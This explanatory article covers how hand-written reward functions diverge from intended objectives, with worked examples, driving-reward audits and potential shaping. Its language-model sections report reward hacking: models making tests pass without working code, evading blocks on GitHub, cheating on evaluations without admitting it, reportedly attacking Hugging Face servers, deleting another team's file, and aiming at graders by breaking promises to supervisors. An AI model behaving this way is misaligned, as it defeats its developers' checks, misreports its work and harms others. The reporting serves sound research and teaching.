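# Why hand-written reward functions can miss the intended objective, and how inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover it

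## What is a reward function, and how can it miss what its author wants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions one after another, learns from numerical feedback. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as high as it can. Engineers have used this method for backgammon, Go, robot control, autonomous driving and large language models. People often write the reward function by hand, and what they write may differ from what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well.

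A reward function is appealing because it specifies a result and leaves the means open. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A reward function can also remain useful when circumstances change. If a road closes, a list of turns through a town becomes useless, but a reward for arriving early still ranks the remaining routes. Ng and Russell, who first stated the IRL problem formally, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, an article on IRL in the magazine The Gradient. However, anything the reward function omits has no effect on how it ranks results.

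### The decision problem and its vocabulary

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. A transition function τ(s' | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. The MDP also has a distribution over starting states, the reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

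Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), without the next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses R(s, a, s′), which includes it. R(s, a, s′) can always be reduced to R(s, a) by averaging over next states, but the two are then equivalent only for the transition function used to compute the average, and the equivalence may fail when the environment changes.

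Suppose a courier has to take a parcel from A to G. One route goes through a flower bed, B, and takes two steps. The other follows a path through C and D and takes three. Entering G gives a reward of g = 10, entering B gives −c, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. After reaching G, the courier stays there and receives no further reward. The only choice is at A, where the courier can go through the flower bed or take the path.

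A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions. The discounted return of that sequence is the sum of its rewards, each reduced according to its delay:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Chance can enter through the policy or through the environment, so the usual yardstick for a policy is its expected return, J(π). The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π after that. A state's value is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

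V^π(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')]

Here E is the average over actions drawn from the policy and next states drawn from the environment. If the agent acts as well as possible after its first action, the action value becomes the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s, a) available there. An action that reaches this maximum is optimal, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. At least one such policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Every optimal policy maximises J, but Skalse and Abate note that a policy can maximise J without being optimal, because a bad choice in a state it never reaches does not lower J.

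Suppose for now that c = 0. We can then solve the courier's problem by working backwards from the goal. B and D are each one step from G, so each is worth 10. C is one step further back, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. At A, cutting leads to B, so Q*(A, cut) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Walking leads to C, so Q*(A, walk) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The optimal policy is therefore to cut through the flower bed.

### What the author meant and what the author wrote

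*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a Markov decision process defines optimal behaviour once it has a reward function, but doesn't specify where that function came from. In practice, an author writes it for a purpose, so there are three things to distinguish: the intended objective, the written reward and the behaviour. The intended objective is what the author wants the agent to achieve. The written reward is the function the author specifies by hand. The behaviour is the policy that training produces.

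The intended reward is the reward function that expresses the intended objective, if one exists. Some objectives have no such function. Skalse and Abate cite their earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function captures. Much of the literature calls the intended reward the "true" reward and the written one a "proxy".

This section concerns the gap between the intended objective and the written reward. Training can also fail to optimise the reward it uses. For instance, it can produce an agent that stays capable in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this failure as goal misgeneralisation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

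The courier's author wants quick deliveries and intact flowers, and considers a trampled bed worth a penalty of c = 5. But the author thinks only about delivery when writing the reward and leaves out the penalty. The written reward therefore has c = 0, so cutting is worth 9 and walking 8.1, as calculated above. Under the intended reward, cutting is worth −5 + 9 = 4, because the courier loses 5 on the first step and collects the discounted 10 on the second. Walking is still worth 8.1.

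Regret puts a number on the damage. It is the value lost, measured by the intended reward, by following a given policy and not the best one:

regret(π) = max over π' of J(π') − J(π), with both terms computed from the intended reward

For the courier who cuts, the regret is 8.1 − 4 = 4.1, about half of the available value. It is less than the full 5 because cutting brings the parcel to G one step sooner, which is worth 0.9. Longer training would not reduce the regret, since the policy is already optimal for the reward the author wrote.

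The two reward functions differ only on the step from A into B, where the intended reward is 5 lower. This difference reverses the ranking of the two routes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) considers a proxy reward faulty whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. By that standard, a written reward can have all the wrong numbers and still be harmless if it ranks the options correctly.

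### Counting how often a policy collects each reward

Value functions bury the rewards inside a recursion, which makes it awkward to ask what a change to one reward does to a whole policy. The occupancy measure, written η, removes the recursion. For each possible step from s to s' by action a, it adds up the probabilities that the policy takes that step at time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and discounts each by its delay:

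η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s')

So η is a discounted count of how often the policy takes each step. The expected return follows by changing the order of a sum. By definition, J(π) adds up, over time, the discounted average reward at each moment. The average reward at time t is the sum, over all possible steps, of the probability of the step at that time multiplied by its reward. The reward for a given step is the same whenever the agent takes it, so one can move it outside the sum over time, and what stays inside is exactly η(s, a, s'). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) sets out this derivation line by line, with an extra factor of 1 − γ that makes the counts sum to 1. Without that factor, the result is

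J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') · R(s, a, s') = η·R

The courier's two routes give these counts:

| Step | η if cutting | η if walking | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| B to G | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A to C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D to G | 0 | 0.81 | 10 | 10 |
| staying at G | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying a column of counts by a column of rewards, row by row, and adding the products reproduces the values 9, 8.1, 4 and 8.1. Each column of counts sums to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), because total discounted time is the same for every policy. Policies differ only in how that total is divided among the rows.

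A policy's intended and written values differ by η multiplied by the difference between the two rewards, so an error on one step matters in proportion to how often the policy takes that step. A courier who walks never enters B, so that policy is worth 8.1 under both rewards. A courier who cuts enters B at once, with a count of 1, so that policy's two values differ by the full 5.

If the courier chooses at random, cutting with probability p, the counts are a weighted average of the two columns. The written value is then 8.1 + 0.9p and the intended value is 8.1 − 4.1p, so increasing p raises both the written value and the regret. The possible occupancy measures here form a line segment with the two deterministic policies at its ends. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a convex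 polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies, and each reward function is a linear function on it. Finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear programming problem, which means maximising a linear function over such a solid. A maximum always occurs at a corner, and for the written reward that corner is p = 1.

### Why not just write a better reward?

If the only problem is one flower bed, the courier's author can fix the reward function by adding the missing penalty. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that people can typically fix a faulty objective by modifying it, and that most recorded failures have been benign. But an author has to notice an omission before fixing it, and the omission may not show up in the environment where the author tests the agent.

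Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards quick progress and discourages driving on grass. Later the robot meets lava. Alice never thought of lava, her reward assigns it an essentially arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. On every map without lava, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so no amount of testing there could have told the two apart. The courier's author would be in the same position after testing in a garden where B was bare gravel. (The same paper mentions a different kind of failure, a racing boat that circled to collect points and never won the race.)

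Marklund and colleagues model this ignorance by assuming that, given the author's true preferences, the proxy reward is statistically independent of the environment. In other words, the author writes the reward without knowing what the agent will find there. The agent chooses its policy with full knowledge of the environment, so a capable agent can find shortcuts that the author had no reason to penalize.

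Even an author who knows everything that matters has to choose how much weight to give each thing. With a penalty of 0.5 for crossing the flower bed, the courier would still trample the flowers, because cutting across would be worth 8.5 and going around would be worth 8.1. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade one desirable thing against another.

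*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or changed the features by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. Eight publications from one field are a small sample. But this procedure only works if the researchers can recognise good driving when they see it, so they evidently knew more about what they wanted than they had put into the formula.

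The case for learning rewards is that people often cannot write down the reward they mean, but an expert's behaviour carries information about it, as when a courier who knows the garden keeps walking round the flower bed. That information may still be too incomplete to recover the intended reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* notes that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the expert's reward produces their actions, and people do not reliably act optimally.

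How much these difficulties matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using it to imitate someone and using it to understand what they want. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept an inferred reward that misstates the driver's reasons, as long as it helps the copying. But the reward has to represent those reasons correctly if the engineer wants to know what the driver was trying to achieve and have a machine pursue it.

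## How have hand-written rewards gone wrong in practice?

Researchers have recorded failures of hand-written rewards for decades, and the causes fall into roughly four groups. Designers reward something easy to measure in place of the goal, leave out something that matters, or include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Sometimes they add a bonus to speed up learning, and the agent gets more reward from the bonus than from doing the task. One reward can have several of these faults.

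### Four causes

The boat that never finished its race belongs to the first group. In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, and most players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

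The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote the score that served as the reward. They wrote it for people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course anyway. It worked well enough for those players, but badly for an agent trained only on the score.

An omission caused the failure in GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by generating variants and keeping the ones that score best. Janelle Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) describes how GenProg had to eliminate sorting errors in a list and did so by cutting the list short. The score measured whether the items were in order but not whether any were missing. GenProg uses evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but its score serves the same purpose as a reward, and the mistake is the same kind as the courier's missing penalty for trampled flowers.

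In the best-known case of a misleading bonus, an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who reported the work in 1998, at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because every lap earned the bonus again. Randløv and Alstrøm added that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, which made the circling easy to keep up.

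A wrong weight is harder to spot, because the formula includes everything that matters. In the courier example, the penalty c determines how much risk the courier will accept. Suppose cutting through the flower bed damages the flowers only with probability q. Cutting through is then worth 9 − cq on average and walking is still worth 8.1, so the two are equal when q = 0.9/c. With the intended penalty of c = 5, the courier should cut through only if the risk of damage is below 18%. With c = 1, it will cut through at any risk up to 90%. Published rewards for autonomous driving have had this fault on a much larger scale.

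### What driving rewards treat as acceptable

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, reviews 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They include every such paper the researchers found at top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, plus some from respected driving venues. The researchers studied ten in detail, largely by corresponding with their authors. They also developed eight sanity checks for judging a reward function separately from the algorithm that will optimise it. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

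| Sanity check | What it looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive and not for the outcome | 13 of 19 clearly had them, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | Disagreement with an obvious human preference | 7 of 9 put a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | How much risk of crashing the reward makes acceptable | 9 of 9 too lenient |
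| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | None catastrophic; one car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards tuned until the agent does well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details of the problem | 9 of 10 |

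Shaping here means extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane or steering straight. A sensible-sounding penalty for changing lanes still applies when the car ought to move away from someone who is driving erratically. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated it from the reward for the real task or discussed whether it changed which policy was best.

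The researchers compared the total reward for a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave it the higher total. This can happen when the reward for completing half the trip is larger than the penalty for the collision.

The other two rewards put the trips in the right order, so the question for them is how much risk they accept. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. At some value of p, sending the car out has the same expected total as leaving it parked:

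p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

G is the sum of the rewards over a trip, without discounting. At that value of p the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash itself adds half a trip. The reward therefore treats driving as worthwhile if the distance the car covers per collision is at least

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a successful trip

Suppose a made-up reward gives 10 for completing a 1 km trip, −40 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The equation gives p = 0.8, or four good trips per crash, so a car that crashes every 4.5 km scores as well as one that stays parked. When staying parked is worth 0, p/(1 − p) equals the crash penalty divided by the trip reward. Requiring 100,000 km between crashes would therefore mean raising the penalty from 40 to about a million, which someone choosing weights by feel is unlikely to do.

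Knox and colleagues compared their results with estimates of how often US drivers crash. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real-world safety is an unfair standard. The calculation also shows only what driving would be acceptable under the rewards, and the trained cars may have driven differently.

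A low collision penalty can be reasonable because, under a high one, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it is better off not moving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The low value is then explicitly a temporary training aid, and the designer still has to specify the true penalty.

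### Watching people tune a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people tune rewards by trial and error. They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function this way, and then watched 30 people design reward functions. The 30 came from four US research universities: 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. The paper calls them experts, although passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

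Each participant had an hour for a small problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants filled in four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

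A very simple reward, 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Still, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in some layouts. Most of these rewards worked when the problem was easy. 83% of participants had a valid reward when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. As with Alice's robot and the lava, testing the rewards that failed only in harder layouts in the easy one could not have exposed the fault.

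Booth and colleagues attribute many of the errors to misunderstanding what a reward is. Most participants (83%) used the four numbers to rate how good each situation was. One of them gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. This ranking of situations is reasonable, but the optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

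A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. Drinking earns 0.3 a step. A lucky trip to the food earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 on each of the nine steps back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Many trips go worse, since the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives. The participant had ranked the situations without considering how the rewards would add up over time, and only 30% of participants said anything to suggest that they had considered it.

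Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000. This test is rather loose, because a large gap in just one of several comparisons was enough for a participant to be counted. A separate computer experiment is more convincing. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. So a designer who gets a good result can't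 tell whether the reward expresses the task or happens to suit the settings.

An hour is short, and the study covers a single toy problem. But the participants had been told exactly what counted as success, an advantage that reward designers rarely have outside a laboratory.

### Language models and written checks

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, and the reward often comes from a hand-written check. The check is typically a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. The developer wants working code, but the reward depends only on passing the tests, so code that passes without working gets the same reward as code that works. Exploiting this gap is called reward hacking.

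Some of the clearest evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces examples from OpenAI models in training. In one, the model plans to make a verification function always return true. In another, it reasons that the tests only call the main program and check its output, so it can skip the real work when the input is empty. Rogero also reports that when the team behind the Qwen coding models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. The OpenAI examples show a flawed written reward in the strict sense, with the test suite playing the role that the score played in CoastRunners.

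Models trained against an exploitable check do not always learn to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking on these problems. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to apply a hack learned on one problem to others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did this much more readily in separate experiments that trained models on examples.

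Most published figures come from tests of finished models rather than from training. The US standards institute, NIST, distinguishes cheating on such evaluations from reward hacking in training. Training is over when these tests are run, so the score no longer shapes the model. Cheating on a test shows what the model has learned to do. A flawed training reward is a likely cause, but the test alone can't establish the cause.

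Models that reward hack often seem to understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in the organisation's scoring code to get impossibly high scores, while showing awareness that users did not want this and disavowing such strategies when asked. Rogero reproduces METR's figures for different prompts, which a misunderstanding of the request would not explain. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

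Other tests have found similar behavior. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by the programming agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most would not admit it.

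Firm instructions help reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

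Cheating rates differ greatly between models in the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It runs 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats each. These estimates are quite uncertain. For example, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

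Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This mistake looks a lot like the trampled flower bed, but the agent was following a request in words, so we can learn little from it about written reward functions.

Rewards that are learned rather than written by hand can evidently go wrong too. In a case from 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins often. According to Rogero, OpenAI explained that it had built a reward model, which scores text, to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that this model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

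### When the model aims at the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research examine a problem that could arise even with a faultless reward. A model may learn to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward, and then aim at that. The researchers call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' goals.

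The researchers separated the two by further training two copies of a model, each on a set of invented documents that described its grader differently. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the reverse is true. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

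They applied this to checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training, of OpenAI's o3 model. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the influence of the supposed grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew on average across 14 coding tests of programming style choices, such as whether to use double quotes, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so these results do not describe the released o3.

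This experiment does not show an error in a written reward. The documents were false, and a perfect grader would have given a reward-seeking model full marks throughout its training, so correcting the reward function would not be enough to rule out the problem. Flawed rewards do seem to make it worse, however. Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version that others had trained to reward-hack.

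### Would a competent designer avoid these mistakes?

Some of the evidence suggests that most of these failures came from carelessness. A bonus for finishing would have given the CoastRunners agent a reason to race, and a penalty for riding away from the goal takes one line to write. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that trial and error had already removed them. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark also suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably, although the figures don't show whether better rewards made the difference.

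Trial and error removes only the faults that people can see. Anyone can see that a boat is going round in circles, but nobody can tell by watching a simulated car that its collision penalty is thousands of times too small. Papers with such penalties have passed peer review at leading conferences. In the Hungry Thirsty study, about half of the participants failed to find a correct reward function, even though one was available and the grid had at most 36 squares.

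*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate driving rewards and found only the eight sanity checks, which people have to apply by hand. It considers one of them, checking whether a reward accidentally encourages undesired behaviour, impractical to do manually in a domain as complex as driving.

Professional test designers leave gaps too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents and sorted past incidents into eight recurring types of flaw. They then built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for exploits in a benchmark. Rogero describes another audit, in which the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the solutions that the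 benchmark had accepted as retrieving a known answer rather than working one out.

Closing one loophole can also lead an agent to look for another. Rogero describes agents that went to GitHub for the test's source code when they could not find leaked answers on the web, and others that looked for copies elsewhere when GitHub was off limits. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. To prevent this with a better check, a designer would have had to foresee a break-in at another company. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception, while SpecBench, a paper on another coding benchmark, found less reward hacking in the more capable models.

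## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged?

Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still rank every policy the same way. Doubling every reward, for example, would not change the courier's behaviour, so the difference should not count as an error. Before judging how wrong a written reward is, it helps to know which differences have no effect. Comparing the numbers directly is a poor guide. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart numerically but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are nearly identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

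The question also matters when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. A learning algorithm then has to work out which of many earlier actions led to the reward. To speed up learning, designers add smaller rewards along the way, and they need to know whether these will change the behaviour the agent finally learns.

### A bonus that stops the courier delivering

Suppose the courier can also step back from C to A. The author uses the intended reward, with the flower penalty of 5, so walking is worth 8.1 and cutting is worth 4. To help the courier find the path, the author adds a bonus of 2 for each entry to C. A courier who walks to G now collects 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. But a courier who shuttles between A and C enters C on every other step, and collects

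2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53

The best policy is now to shuttle forever without delivering the parcel. Shuttling is worth 0 under the intended reward, so the regret is 8.1, about twice the regret from trampling the flowers.

A bonus below 1.9 would have been harmless here, because shuttling beats delivering only if the bonus exceeds 10(1 − γ²) and γ is 0.9. But at γ = 0.95, the threshold drops to 0.975. A bonus of 1.5 would then make shuttling worth 15.4 and delivering 10.5, and testing the bonus only at γ = 0.9 would not have revealed this.

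### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

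[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the next one takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the sequence never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a physical force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on its endpoints.

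*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, derives the same result from the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*(s, a) gives the equation for the shaped problem, so the shaped action values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. The identity holds for the action values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

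The courier's bonus becomes potential shaping if Φ(C) = 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 and every other potential is 0. Entering C still earns 0.9 × Φ(C) = 2, but leaving it now incurs a penalty of 2.22, whether the courier goes on to D or back to A. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 2, which exactly cancels the bonus.

| | Intended reward | Plain bonus of 2 | Potential Φ(C) = 2.22 | Potential Φ = V* |
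|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −5 | −5 | −5 | −4.1 |
| B to G | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | −2.22 | −1.71 |
| C to D | 0 | 0 | −2.22 | 0 |
| D to G | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of walking | 8.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Value of cutting | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4.1 |
| Value of shuttling | 0 | 10.53 | 0 | −8.1 |

The last column uses each state's optimal value as its potential. Klassen notes that this choice makes the optimal value 0 in every state, which would make learning easy. Every correct step gets a reward of 0, and every mistake immediately gets a penalty equal to the long-run value it loses. The −4.1 for stepping into the flower bed is the regret of cutting, with the sign reversed. This reward gives 0 for delivering the parcel, but it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does.

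A designer can use a rough estimate of the optimal values as the potential, since knowing them exactly would make training unnecessary. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, so Ng and colleagues estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. A bad estimate may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts from suitably adjusted action values, so the potential is in effect a first guess at those values.

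For the same reason, potential shaping cannot repair a faulty reward. If the author had forgotten the flower penalty, cutting would beat walking by 0.9 with any potential.

### Why other bonuses can change the best policy

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus other than potential shaping changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and original reward. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of bonus guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works.

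To see why, suppose that a bonus F is safe in every environment and with every original reward. It must then be safe when the original reward is 0 everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that case, so every policy must still be optimal with F as the only reward. If two endless paths from the same state earned different totals, an agent able to choose between them would have a better and a worse option. The total must therefore depend only on the starting state. Call it T(s). Taking one step and then carrying on from s' gives

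T(s) = F(s, a, s') + γT(s')

This rearranges to F(s, a, s') = T(s) − γT(s'), which is potential shaping with Φ = −T.

The original version of this converse allows any state to follow any other, but designers usually know that some transitions are impossible. Someone who builds a robot for a grid of rooms may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make other bonuses safe. Their proof requires only that, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

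Other bonuses can still be harmless, as the courier's bonus of 1.5 shows, but the designer has to check them in the particular environment.

The bicycle agent in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) gained reward by circling, just as the courier does by shuttling between A and C. On every lap it received a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away.

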